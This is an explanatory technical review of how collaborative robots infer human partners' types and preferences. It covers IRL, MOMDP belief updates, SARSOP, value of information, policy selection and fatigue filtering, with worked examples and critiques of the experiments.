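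A person who mixes strategies is harder to classify. Suppose someone places two screws, has the robot drill one, and then places the third. The efficient group never places twice in a row, and the safe group never places a screw after drilling, so with these idealised groups the sequence has probability zero under both matrices. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but the update that Nikolaidis and colleagues give does not include this correction. The problem is worse in larger tasks, because a few demonstrators leave most entries of a large matrix at zero.

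The algorithm also needs the number of groups as an input. In 2014, the researchers tried every number from two to ten, with twenty random starts for each, and chose the number with the best Bayesian information criterion. This score is the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty of (K/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of sequences and K here is the number of free entries in all the matrices. With six actions and 54 sequences, each extra group adds 30 free entries, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 60 to improve the score. Because the researchers started at two, they could not have found that everyone belonged to a single group. For the 2015 box experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues instead stopped adding groups when another one no longer reduced the spread within groups by much, and settled on four.

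### One reward for each group

Everyone in a group is treated as the same type, so nothing about the person is hidden and the task becomes an ordinary MDP. The system can then run feature matching on each group separately. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that this method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the demonstrators, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it in these terms.

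The guarantee applies to a mixture of policies. A robot using the mixture picks one policy at random at the start of the task, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. But the planner in the box system needs a single reward function for each type, so Nikolaidis and colleagues used two simplifications that the guarantee doesn't cover. In the 2014 version, they averaged the reward weights from the second half of the algorithm's rounds. Later, they kept only the reward for the most heavily weighted policy in the mixture.

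Keeping only the most heavily weighted policy can make the robot overshoot. Suppose a group wants the box moved 12 cm to the left, the arm can move it up to 20 cm, and the only feature is horizontal position. The algorithm starts with a random policy, which leaves the box near the centre on average. Its second policy moves the box the full 20 cm, because a reward proportional to position always favours the extreme. Following the second policy 60% of the time and the first 40% gives the right average, so the algorithm stops. If the engineer keeps only the second policy, the robot moves the box 20 cm every time, which is 8 cm too far. A separate feature for each position would avoid this.

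The amount of data is another concern. Abbeel and Ng showed that it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where *k* is the number of features, ε is the tolerated loss in total reward and δ is the chance of failure. With three features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerated loss of one tenth of the largest possible total, the formula gives about 2,900 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and practical tasks usually need far fewer. Still, fifteen demonstrators in four groups leave about four people per group, so the evidence that the learned rewards were good enough has to come from the experiment.

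### Treating the type as a hidden variable

The robot has four reward functions but doesn't know which one fits its new partner. The standard model for planning with hidden information is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot keeps a probability for every state it might be in. The box task has 726 box positions and four partner types, which makes 2,904 states.

The robot is holding the box and can observe its position, so only the person's type is hidden. Ong, Png and colleagues developed the mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP) for such cases in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*. It splits the state into a visible part *x*, here the position and tilt of the box, and a hidden part *y*, here the person's type. The robot's belief then needs only four probabilities, one for each type. The reward depends on *x*, *y* and the robot's action, so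 each learned reward function gives the rewards for one value of *y*.

The transition probabilities cover both parts of the state, so the model could in principle let a person's type change. The observation function links the hidden type to what the robot can see, here a movement of the person's hand, by giving the probability of each observation for each type.

Splitting the state makes planning much faster. A planner stores its estimates of future reward as lists of numbers. For the box task, each list has 2,904 entries in an ordinary POMDP but only four in a MOMDP. According to Ong and colleagues' analysis, this speeds up the basic step of updating a list by a factor equal to the number of visible states, here 726. Each short list is valid for only one box position, but the split still saved a lot of time in their tests. Planning for a simulated pursuit game with 3,080 states took 19 seconds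 instead of 736 to reach the same score, and planning for an underwater navigation task took 112 seconds instead of 3,463.

### Updating the belief by hand

After each action *a* by the robot and each observation *o*, the robot computes a new probability for every type:

$$b'(y') = \eta\, O(x', y', a, o) \sum_{y} T_x(x, y, a, x')\, T_y(x, y, a, x', y')\, b(y)$$

Here *b* is the old belief, *O* is the observation function, and *x′* is the new position of the box. T_x is the probability that the box moves from *x* to *x′*, and T_y is the probability that the person's type changes from *y* to *y′*. The constant η makes the new probabilities add up to one.

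Most of this drops out in the box task. If the type stays fixed, T_y is one when *y′* equals *y* and zero otherwise, so only one term of the sum remains. If the box moves in the same way for every type, T_x cancels out too. That leaves Bayes' rule:

$$b'(y) = \frac{O(x', y, a, o)\, b(y)}{\sum_{j} O(x', j, a, o)\, b(j)}$$

Suppose there are two types, A and B, and the robot starts with even odds. The person makes three movements, each twice as likely under A as under B. Each movement doubles the odds in favour of A, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. The robot's belief in A is 67% after the first movement, 80% after the second and 89% after the third. If a fourth movement is twice as likely under B, the belief returns to 80%. If there are four equally likely types instead, and each of the first three movements is twice as likely under A as under any other type, the belief in A rises to only 40%,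 57% and 73%, because it starts at 25%.

The factor of two in this example comes from the observation function, which Nikolaidis and colleagues chose manually. The learned rewards couldn't supply this function directly, because they score what the robot does with the box and assign no probability to a hand movement. In the 2014 version, the function was a two-dimensional bell curve for each type, centred on where that type of person's hand was likely to be. The engineers set each curve's centre and width.

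These settings can greatly affect how fast the robot becomes confident. Suppose that, on a single left-right axis, the curve for left-side workers is centred 30 cm left of the middle and the curve for right-side workers 30 cm right of it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 30 cm, a hand 10 cm left of the middle is about twice as likely under the left type, and observing it once raises the belief in that type from 50% to 66%. If the standard deviation is 15 cm, the same hand position is 14 times as likely, and the belief rises from 50% to 94%. The standard deviation has this effect even though it was not learned from demonstrations.

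The update also treats every observation as new evidence. If the robot sampled a motionless hand ten times and counted each sample as two-to-one evidence for one type, its odds for that type would rise to about 1,000 to 1 while the person did nothing. The 2015 system avoided the most obvious form of this error. Eight cameras tracked a glove on the person's hand, and the software averaged the glove's position over fixed intervals. It registered an action only when two consecutive averages differed by more than a threshold.

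In 2014, Nikolaidis and colleagues demonstrated a robot's belief about a worker's type changing during a task. Clustering demonstrations from six people had produced two types of worker: those who refinish the left side of the box first and those who start with the right. A new worker first moved to the right, which raised the robot's belief in the right-first type, but the robot kept the box still. The worker then walked towards the robot and slightly to the left. The belief shifted, and once it was strong enough, the robot moved the box to the left and turned it.

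### Choosing a move before the type is certain

Nobody programmed the robot to wait. Waiting came out of the planner's calculation of expected reward, which a small example can reproduce. Suppose that presenting the side the person wants earns 10, presenting the wrong side loses 10, and each step of waiting costs 2. There are two types of worker, left and right, and at each step a worker moves towards their preferred side with probability 2/3. The robot can choose among three plans:

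- *Present the left side now.* This earns 10 if the person is the left type and −10 if they are the right type.
- *Present the right side now.* This earns −10 with a left type and 10 with a right type.
- *Wait one step, then present the side the person moves towards.* With either type, this earns 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10 − 2, or about 1.3.

Each plan has a list of numbers, one per partner type, called an α-vector. A plan's value is the average of these numbers, weighted by the robot's belief in each type. At even odds, presenting either side is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1.3, so the robot waits. Once its belief in the left type reaches 67%, presenting the left side is worth 3.3, and the robot should present it. If the penalty for a mistake were 40 instead of 10, the robot should keep waiting until its belief reached 80%.

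The full policy for the box robot works in the same way. For each box position *x*, the planner stores a set Γ(x) of α-vectors, each labelled with the first action of its plan. The robot finds the vector with the highest value,

$$V(x, b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma(x)} \sum_{y} \alpha(y)\, b(y)$$

and takes the action on its label. The robot doesn't have to commit to a type first, since the whole belief enters the calculation. If a move would give useful information about the person, the same calculation can favour it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) pursues this idea by having a robot steer people into situations where those with different goals would act differently.

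Finding good α-vectors is difficult because the number of possible plans grows very quickly as the task gets longer. The box system used *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008), a planner designed to avoid most of that work. It computes plans only for beliefs sampled near those the robot could reach by acting optimally. In the small example, repeated leftward movements could take the belief to 67%, 80%, 89% and beyond. But a robot that acts optimally presents the box at 67%, so the planner doesn't have to compute a plan for 80%.

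This seems circular, because the planner must know the best policy to know which beliefs that policy can reach. SARSOP gets around this by improving both together. It keeps a lower bound on the achievable reward, given by the plans found so far, and an optimistic upper bound. It then repeats three steps:

1. *Sample.* Starting from the initial belief, the planner follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. This adds new beliefs to a tree.
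2. *Back up.* The planner works back towards the initial belief and improves the estimates along the way, using what it has found at the later beliefs.
3. *Prune.* It discards beliefs that only a provably worse action would lead to, and α-vectors that are no longer best near any sampled belief.

The planner, SARSOP, stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough or time runs out. Kurniawati and colleagues compared it with HSVI2, the strongest earlier planner they knew of, on six simulated tasks, and SARSOP was substantially better on five. In one task, a robot follows a person around a home so that it can help when called. This task has 5,408 states, nearly twice as many as the box task, and SARSOP took 16 minutes while HSVI2 took 48. All this computation happens before the person arrives, so during the task the robot only has to update four probabilities and compare some short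 lists. The public version of the software, AdaCompNUS's *SARSOP*, uses the mixed-observability form.

Because the planner focuses on the optimally reachable region, its policy may be poor at beliefs outside that region, according to *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026). That paper still uses SARSOP to obtain near-optimal baselines, with a one-step lookahead before each action to compensate. A human partner could plausibly expose the same weakness by moving in ways that are very improbable under the observation function, since such movements may produce beliefs that the planner hardly explored.

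### Thirty people, one box and three ways to control it

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 36 people, none of whom were among the fifteen demonstrators. Each person refinished the box under three conditions:

- *Manual command.* The participant told the robot aloud how to move the box.
- *Hand-coded rewards.* An expert studied the demonstrations, sorted the demonstrators into four types by their final position, and wrote a reward function for each type. The expert kept adjusting the rewards until the resulting policy was satisfactory.
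- *Learned rewards.* The clustering algorithm found the four types, and IRL supplied the rewards.

Both automatic conditions used a MOMDP, the SARSOP planner and a hand-set observation function. Every participant worked from all four standing positions, and the researchers balanced the six possible orders of the conditions across participants. They dropped two people who left part of the survey blank, then one randomly chosen person from each of the other four order groups to keep the groups equal, which left 30 participants.

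In the survey, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used learned rewards than when they commanded it (p < 0.01). The same was true of hand-coded rewards (p < 0.01). Both differences are unsurprising, because a robot that moves only on command cannot anticipate anything. The comparison between learned and hand-coded rewards is more informative, and those anticipation ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.34).

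Participants found the robot more responsive with learned rewards than with hand-coded ones (p = 0.01). Responsiveness ratings also differed significantly between hand-coded rewards and manual command (p = 0.01), but not between learned rewards and manual command (p = 0.20). This pattern implies that people found the robot least responsive with hand-coded rewards. Equivalence tests indicated that participants rated the robot similarly with learned and hand-coded rewards on intelligence, accuracy, anticipation, trustworthiness and smoothness of movement.

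Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the gain in responsiveness to the clustering algorithm, which grouped people using the whole sequence of actions by person and robot, whereas the expert grouped them by where they ended up. This is plausible, but the two conditions also differed in their reward functions. A fourth condition, with the algorithm's groups and the expert's rewards, could have separated the two explanations.

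The times were less clear-cut. The table gives means in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Condition | Completion time | Time the person was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards | 102.8 (8.33) | 85.2 (8.3) |
| Hand-coded rewards | 111.4 (8.85) | 92.9 (7.67) |
| Manual command | 107.4 (33.0) | 89.8 (33.7) |

The learned system was fastest on average, but neither completion time nor idle time differed significantly between the conditions. However, completion times varied about four times as much under manual command as with learned rewards, because some people quickly worked out how to move the box while others took a long time or gave redundant commands. A factory may value this consistency even without a faster average, since predictable times make it easier to schedule the next step.

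After seeing these results, the researchers looked at each standing position separately. At the far-left position, a few simple moves brought the box to a comfortable place, and manual command was significantly faster than the learned system. The learned system was significantly faster at the middle-left and far-right positions (p < 0.01 for each of these comparisons). Nikolaidis and colleagues also describe people struggling to direct the box at the middle-right position, but they report no significant difference there. They suggest that giving orders works best when the right moves are obvious, and that anticipation helps when people would have to work them out. The data fit this explanation, but a pattern found after the fact needs a new experiment to confirm it. Apart from speed, some participants preferred to stay in control of the robot.

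### How much of this was due to types?

The experiment is good evidence that clustering and IRL can replace an expert's hand-tuning. The learned model did at least as well as the expert's on the survey and showed no significant disadvantage in time. It also worked for people who had given no demonstrations, which is the purpose of learning types.

The evidence that people have stable types of their own is weaker, because the experiment assigned standing positions and one participant could need four placements in a single session. A sensor that detected where the person stood might have worked nearly as well as inference from hand movements. The preferred placement for each position also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot could adapt when someone changed their mind or grew tired.

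No condition used a single policy for everybody, so the results don't show how much the robot gained from distinguishing types. Nikolaidis and colleagues also did not report how often the robot settled on the correct type. A robot could get good ratings while often confusing two types that want the box in nearly the same place.

The screw task fills part of the gap, because participants chose for themselves whether to be safe or efficient. Nikolaidis and colleagues also used it to test what happens when people depart from their demonstrations. In simulation, they replaced a growing share of each person's screw placements with random ones. The type-based robot's reward hardly changed, but the reward fell for a robot that had learned an individual model by cross-training. The type-based robot had data on how everyone in the group wanted the drilling done, so it could handle situations that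 a given person had never demonstrated. However, it estimated each person's type from three complete demonstrations by that person before the work began. The box experiment tested recognition during the work, but neither experiment tested this with preferences that people had chosen for themselves.

Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed several extensions. The most direct is to learn the observation function from each group's demonstrations instead of setting it by hand. Another is to adapt the method to less structured settings such as homes, where a robot can't assume it always knows which step of the task it has reached. They also suggested refining a type's policy for the individual. The box robot only chooses among group profiles, so this change would bring the system closer to what *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) calls personalisation, in which a robot keeps and updates a model of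 one specific person.

Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues, including Nikolaidis, later argued in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) that the box task was simple enough for one round of clustering because people's preferences showed mostly in the robot's final position. They asked people to assemble an IKEA bookcase with 32 connections in any order, and 18 finished. The researchers grouped these participants first by the order of the main stages, such as joining the boards before adding the shelves, and then by how they carried out each stage. For example, some attached every shelf on one side before turning to the other, while others finished both sides of each shelf in turn.

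This system predicts which part the person will need next, so that a robot can fetch it, but it does not learn rewards. To recognise a new person's group, it calculates what fraction of each group's members had gone through the same stages up to that point, and weights this by group size. When Nemlekar and colleagues left out one person at a time, clustering on individual actions predicted the next part correctly 69% of the time. Clustering on stages raised this to 80%, and adding the second round raised it to 82%. In an online version of the task, the 52 players who completed every game took 56 seconds on average with assistance and 67 without (p = 0.036).

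Part of the remaining error came from moments when people who had so far worked identically began to diverge, since nothing in their earlier actions showed which way they would go. The rest came from people who did not belong to any group, at least four of the 18. If a person works through the stages in an order that nobody in the data has used, the system gives every group a probability of zero and picks one at random.

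## Should the robot commit to its best guess, hedge or test it?

A robot that is unsure of its partner's type can *commit* by acting as if the most likely type were certain, *hedge* by choosing the action with the best average result over all types, or *test* its guess with an action that will reveal the type.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a robot fetches one of two fittings for a worker. Its reward is 10 for the right fitting and −10 for the wrong one. The robot can also hold its gripper between the two bins and see which way the worker reaches. This test reduces the reward by 1 because it takes time, and we assume for now that it always identifies the right fitting.

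If the robot is 70% confident that the worker wants fitting A, fetching A is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Testing first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, because the robot then always fetches the right fitting. At a confidence of *p*, fetching A is worth 20*p* − 10, so it is better than testing only when *p* is above 95%.

The most that a robot should pay for an answer is the value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_{o} P(o)\, \max_a E[R(a) \mid o] \;-\; \max_a E[R(a)]$$

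Here *o* is a possible answer and R(a) is the reward for action *a*. The first term is the expected reward if the robot chooses after seeing the answer, and the second is the expected reward if it chooses now. At 70% the difference is 10 − 4 = 6, and at 95% it is 1, which equals the reward lost by running the test.

Real tests are less reliable. If the worker's reach points to the right bin only 80% of the time, following it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, so committing is better once the robot is more than 75% sure of fitting A. Above 80%, this test would be worthless even without the 1 subtracted for running it, because fitting A would remain more likely even after a reach toward the other bin. Testing is more useful when the answer applies to repeated choices. If the worker needs the same fitting ten times and the robot has no other way to learn which, a perfect test is better than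 committing until the robot is 99.5% sure.

If the robot can only choose between two fittings, hedging and committing lead to the same action. They differ when another action suits both types reasonably well. Suppose the robot can bring a heavier tray with both fittings, which earns a reward of 5 whoever the worker is. At 70% belief, a robot that commits still fetches A, for an expected reward of 4, while a robot that hedges brings the tray until its belief passes 75%. The perfect test beats both at 70%.

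*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) includes a simulated example of such a safe option. In one of the games adapted for the experiments, a corner of a grid gives a reward of 1 if two agents both go there, and the centre gives 0.2 to an agent that goes alone. Neither agent can move again after arriving, so heading for the corner has the higher expected reward if the partner has more than a 20% chance of going there too. The researchers also found that a component trained to predict the partner's actions helped less when the partner's goals were easier to see.

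### A hedging robot and a testing robot

The box system's planner looks several steps ahead, so its expected rewards already include the value of information. Many robots plan using only their current belief, so engineers have to add an incentive to test that belief.

*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) compared the two approaches directly. A person and a robot cleared objects from a workspace and had to handle the heavy ones together. Each had preferences about which objects to handle, and the robot had to infer the person's. One version of the robot maximised expected reward under its current belief about those preferences. The other added a bonus for actions that led to situations where the person's next choice could reveal especially much about them. The bonus switched off once the person's most likely preferences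 would all lead to the same choice.

With simulated partners and 100 random sets of preferences, the bonus reduced the reward in the first round, partly because the robot sometimes stood still to gather information. It did not significantly improve the reward in later rounds. The task was small, so the partner's ordinary choices probably revealed most of what the robot needed.

In a pilot with five people, teams with the testing robot earned 86% of the best possible reward in the last of three rounds, compared with 72% for the hedging robot. Five people are too few to rule out chance, and Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests on these results.

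### Choosing from a library of policies

In the examples so far, the robot chooses a single action, but it can also choose a way of working and keep it for an entire task. *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots* (Görür, Rosman and Albayrak, 2019) applies this approach to workers who differ in expertise, stamina, attention and collaborativeness (how willingly they accept the robot's help).

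Alternatively, one large planning model could include every kind of worker as a hidden type. Four features with three levels each would already give 81 types. Görür and colleagues argue that such models become slower to solve and less accurate as they cover more kinds of behaviour, citing the box system's limited number of types as an example. A single model also needs accurate transition probabilities and rewards for everyone the robot might meet, which they consider unrealistic. Learning a new policy for each worker on the job would avoid this, but it takes too long, and the trial and error could be dangerous.

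Their method, Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection (ABPS), instead builds a library of policies in advance. Each policy comes from its own, smaller model of a worker who may become tired, distracted or unable to do the task. The policy handles these short-term changes, while ABPS chooses between policies based on the worker's longer-term type.

To prepare ABPS, the researchers ran 20 policies with 16 simulated types of worker for 50 tasks each, or 16,000 tasks in all. This produced two models:

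- The *observation model* gives the probability of what the robot will see during a task, for each type and policy. It uses six signals, including whether the worker looks around, stands idle, fails at the task or warns the robot off.
- The *performance model* gives the probability of each level of reward, for each type and policy.

After every task, ABPS updates its belief about the type with the observation model. Because this model takes account of the policy the robot was using, the same warning gesture can count differently after a pushy policy than after a patient one. ABPS then picks the policy that is most likely to beat the best expected reward available under the current belief:

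$$\pi' = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{y} b(y)\, P(U > U_b \mid y, \pi)$$

where *U* is the reward from the task and U_b is that best expected reward. This is neither pure hedging nor pure testing. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that its partner is the tired type. A cautious policy earns 4 or 6 with equal probability, whoever the partner is, so it averages 5. A bolder one earns 8 with a tired type and 0 with a rested one, for an average of 4.8. A hedging robot would choose the cautious policy. ABPS chooses the bolder one, because it has a 60% chance of earning more than 5 and the cautious policy has only a 50% chance. The result will also tell the robot more about its partner.

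Görür and colleagues tested ABPS on a simulated conveyor belt, where a worker inspects products and puts them in containers. The robot has to judge when the worker needs help. If it waits too long, the product falls into a bin for uninspected goods. If it steps in too soon, the worker may wave it away and become less cooperative. With new, randomly generated workers, ABPS came close to the best policy in the library after about six tasks.

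In a longer test, a different worker took over every 30 tasks without the robot being told. The table compares ABPS with the single policy that did best overall in training.

| Average result | ABPS | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the worker | 31 | 75.2 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 92% | 84% |
| Time per task | 26.0 s | 30.5 s |

ABPS had its largest advantage over the single policy with uncooperative workers. It switched to a policy under which the robot encouraged them and stepped in only when time was running out. Under the single policy, the robot tended to take over and then had to stop when the worker objected.

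These results support having several policies, but they don't show that several policies work better than one large model, because Görür and colleagues did not build a large model with all 16 types for comparison. They kept to 16 types because more would have made recognition in ABPS slower and less accurate. They assumed that a mixture of these extreme types could represent any new worker, but Bayes' rule tends to concentrate the belief on the single closest type as evidence builds up. All the workers, in both training and testing, came from the same kind of simulation.

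### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

ABPS learns from whatever the worker happens to do. A robot can also arrange the work so that the person's next action is more informative. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, from September 2026, calls the situations to aim for *critical decision points*. These are states in which people with different goals would do different things next. The method scores each state *s* by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

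$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_i(\cdot \mid s,H),\, \bar{\pi}_j(\cdot \mid s,H)\big)$$

Here *H* is the history of actions, π̄ᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next action under goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With three recipes and a *D* that runs from 0 to 1, the score is 0 if all three call for water next, 2 if two call for salt and one for sugar, and 3 if each calls for something different.

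The researchers tried this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot looks four moves ahead and favours moves that are useful for many recipes and moves that lead the person towards a choice that would reveal the meal. By doing the shared steps itself, it leaves the person with fewer moves that fit several recipes. If the meal could be oatmeal or a parfait, for example, the robot fetches a spoon, which both need, and leaves the person to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait.

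In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted a move. The new method added 0.70 steps. A method that mainly sought information added 7.02, often because it fetched things the recipe did not need. Bayesian Delegation, which in this set-up favoured moves that suited the most likely recipe, added 11.0. In this task, then, committing too early added the most steps, testing without regard to usefulness also added many, and tests that doubled as useful work added almost none. A version of the new method that ignored earlier actions added 9.46 steps and sometimes combined items that no recipe uses together.

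The researchers also used the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider has reason to conceal its goal. The seeker robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In a real room, this seeker caught the hider in about 27 time steps. A seeker that closed in whenever it saw the hider took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 steps longer.

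A researcher drove the hider in that room, and a researcher was also the cook's partner in the two trials with a real robot arm. The method assumes that people make no mistakes and stick to one goal from the robot's list. It also assumes that nobody can skip a turn, and the kitchen strategy depends heavily on this. A real cook who sees the robot fetching every common item could wait for it to finish. The robot also steers people without telling them, which raises a question of consent.

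### Unwilling or unable?

Even a revealing action can have more than one explanation. If a worker always leaves the heavy boxes to the robot, the worker may dislike lifting them or may be unable to. IRL would infer a reward function that gives lifting a low score. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (July 2026) took the opposite approach in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They assumed that the robot already knows the goal and the reward, and had it infer what the partner can do.

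A person's physical limits carry over between tasks better than their preferences do. A robot can infer little about how someone likes to wash up from how they like to assemble a bookcase, but if it learns during the assembly that they can't lift heavy objects, it can use that knowledge when helping them wash up.

The method represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. After each task, it samples 500 possible lists and simulates how a team with each list would have done the task. It keeps the lists whose simulated behaviour is close to what happened. If 34 of 40 remaining lists include a capability, the robot assigns an 85% probability to the partner having it. The robot then plans the next task using the capabilities that the partner more likely than not has.

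In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with ten capabilities, the method got about a fifth of them wrong, although it assigned the partner fewer impossible actions. Two of the three kinds of partner still corrected the robot about as often as before. Many divisions of labour worked equally well, so knowing a partner's capabilities was not enough to predict what the partner would do.

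Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 rounds of the game and ran the inference on the recordings. People rarely followed the one plan the method simulated for each list, so the method rejected nearly every list. A second version simulated up to 50 different plans per list, which lowered the share of wrong capabilities from 49% to 29%, 75% to 39% and 46% to 27% for the three kinds of partner.

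That is a large improvement, but from a weak starting point. The first and third kinds of partner each lacked three of the ten capabilities, so a robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have been wrong on 30% of the capabilities. For these partners, the second version was barely more accurate than that assumption. The restrictions were also rules of the game, and people may handle those differently from a physical limitation such as a sore shoulder.

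### When the person is also learning about the robot

People also adapt to robots, so their actions depend partly on the robot's behavior. Suppose a worker prefers the right side of a box, but the robot keeps presenting the left. After a while the worker gives in and moves left. If the robot counts each leftward movement as evidence that the worker is the type who prefers the left, it soon becomes confident of this. But if any worker would have moved left by then, the movements were a response to the robot's behavior and gave no evidence of the worker's preference.

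To avoid this, the robot needs to model how the person responds to it. An interactive POMDP does so by including the partner's own beliefs and way of adapting in the hidden state. The partner's beliefs may include beliefs about the robot, so researchers limit the depth of this reasoning:

- A *level-0* agent follows a fixed plan and has no model of its partner.
- A *level-1* agent treats its partner as level 0, works out which plan the partner is following and fits in with it.
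- A *level-2* agent treats its partner as level 1, so it takes into account that the partner will adapt to what it does.

Exact planning with beliefs about beliefs takes too much computation. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) approximated it by training agents one level at a time. They trained level-1 agents with partners that followed fixed plans, froze the level-1 agents, and trained a level-2 agent with them as partners.

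Training two adaptive agents together would be simpler, but they tend to develop habits that nobody else shares. In *NestRL*, a fuller account of the method, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained together succeeded every time with their own partners but in only 18.75% of episodes with new ones. Nested training keeps the lower level frozen, so the two agents cannot develop such habits together.

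Both tests used a version of Overcooked in which two players make one of three salads without talking. Each player can reach only half of the ingredients, so they have to choose the same salad. In the first test, the level-2 agent succeeded in 90% of episodes with eight unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. In the second, fuller test, it succeeded in 82% of episodes with simulated partners that could make every salad and 77% with those that could make only some.

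The training seems to matter more than the agent's design. When Biswas and colleagues applied nested training to five other designs, all five improved, from 35–56% to 68–92%. However, the new partners differed from the training partners only in their random starting points, so this test was easier than working with an unfamiliar partner.

The agents also developed their own ways of committing and testing. Level-1 agents usually waited to see what their partner would make. Level-2 agents, which had trained with partners that wait, chose a salad first in 80% of episodes, and their partners followed in 84% of those episodes. When partners could make only some salads, the level-2 agent instead tested them by picking up one ingredient and holding it. The partner fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps if it could make that salad and 29 steps if it could not. When the ingredient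 did not suit the partner, the agent switched in 61% of episodes, but even then the pair finished a salad only 21% of the time.

Committing makes more sense with a partner who will follow. In the fittings example, suppose a worker whom the robot has misread accepts the other fitting 84% of the time, and that it serves them just as well. At 70% belief, committing is then worth about 9.04, slightly more than the 9 from testing. But if accepting the other fitting earns only 2 instead of 10, the value of committing drops to about 7, and testing is better. The first case resembles the salad game, where any finished salad counts as a success, while the second is closer to working with someone who has a real preference and may accept the robot's choice without liking it.

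In the fuller study, 25 people also played the game, each playing with both the level-2 agent and PACE, the strongest of the other methods. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Results improved over the five episodes of a round with the level-2 agent but stayed flat with PACE. People rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it. This is better evidence than the simulations, although the partner was a video game character, not a machine moving within reach of the player.

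## What happens when the person's type changes during the task?

The box robot treats its partner's type as fixed, so it adds every observation to one running total of evidence. This makes its estimate slow to change when the person does. Suppose a tired worker is 4.5 times as likely to stand idle as a rested one, and the robot starts with a 10% belief that its partner is tired. After ten idle steps, the odds that the partner is tired are about 380,000 to 1. If the worker then recovers and resumes work, the robot needs seven steps of work before its estimate favours rested over tired, even if each step is eight times as likely for a rested worker. Meanwhile, it may be moving at the wrong speed beside somebody who is active again.

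### A filter for fatigue

To avoid this, engineers can give the robot a probability for each change of type. These probabilities are the T_y values in the belief update, which were all one or zero in the box task.

Suppose that at each step a rested worker has a 10% chance of becoming fatigued, and a fatigued worker has a 30% chance of recovering. A fatigued worker stands idle 90% of the time and a rested one 20% of the time. The robot again starts with a 10% belief in fatigue. It first works out how the type may have changed since the last step:

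$$0.10 \times 0.7 + 0.90 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

The first product covers a worker who was already fatigued and has not recovered, and the second covers one who has just tired. The robot then sees the worker standing idle and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.9}{0.16 \times 0.9 + 0.84 \times 0.2} \approx 0.46$$

If the worker is still idle at the next step, accounting for the chance of recovery lowers the belief from 46% to 38%, and observing the idling then raises it to 73%. After ten idle steps the belief is 88%, and a single step of work lowers it to 18%. With the fixed-type update, it took seven steps for the more likely type to change.

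The belief that the worker is fatigued also never rises above about 88%, however long the worker stands idle, because at every step the worker may have just recovered. A robot set to speed up only at 90% would therefore never speed up. If something blocks the camera, the belief drifts towards 25%, the share of time that a worker with these probabilities spends fatigued.

The filter still models tiredness crudely. It gives a worker who has been sorting for three hours the same 10% chance of tiring at the next step as one who has just arrived, whereas real fatigue builds up. PRISM can represent this build-up, but only in a finished recording. Tired people also don't always stop. During long inspections, they tend to keep working but miss more, and the filter would classify such a worker as rested.

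### Learning from a team of sorters

The filter only estimates how tired the robot's partner is. The IRL algorithm, TB-DecAIRL, learns from demonstrations how the robot should respond. It extends Dec-AIRL. For that earlier algorithm, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) recorded four pairs of people sorting imitation onions, so that a robot could take one person's place. Each pair sorted ten batches of ten, binning the blemished onions and putting the good ones back.

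Dec-AIRL is a form of adversarial IRL, which alternates between two parts. A *discriminator* looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability *D* that they came from the demonstrators and not from the policies learned so far. This estimate gives the reward:

$$R = \log D - \log(1 - D)$$

An action's reward is about 1.4 if the discriminator gives it an 80% probability of coming from the demonstrators, 0 at 50%, and about -1.4 at 20%. The second part, the *generator*, uses reinforcement learning to find policies that get more of this reward, which makes its behaviour more like the demonstrations. The discriminator then trains again on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. When the discriminator can only guess, the learned behaviour matches the data.

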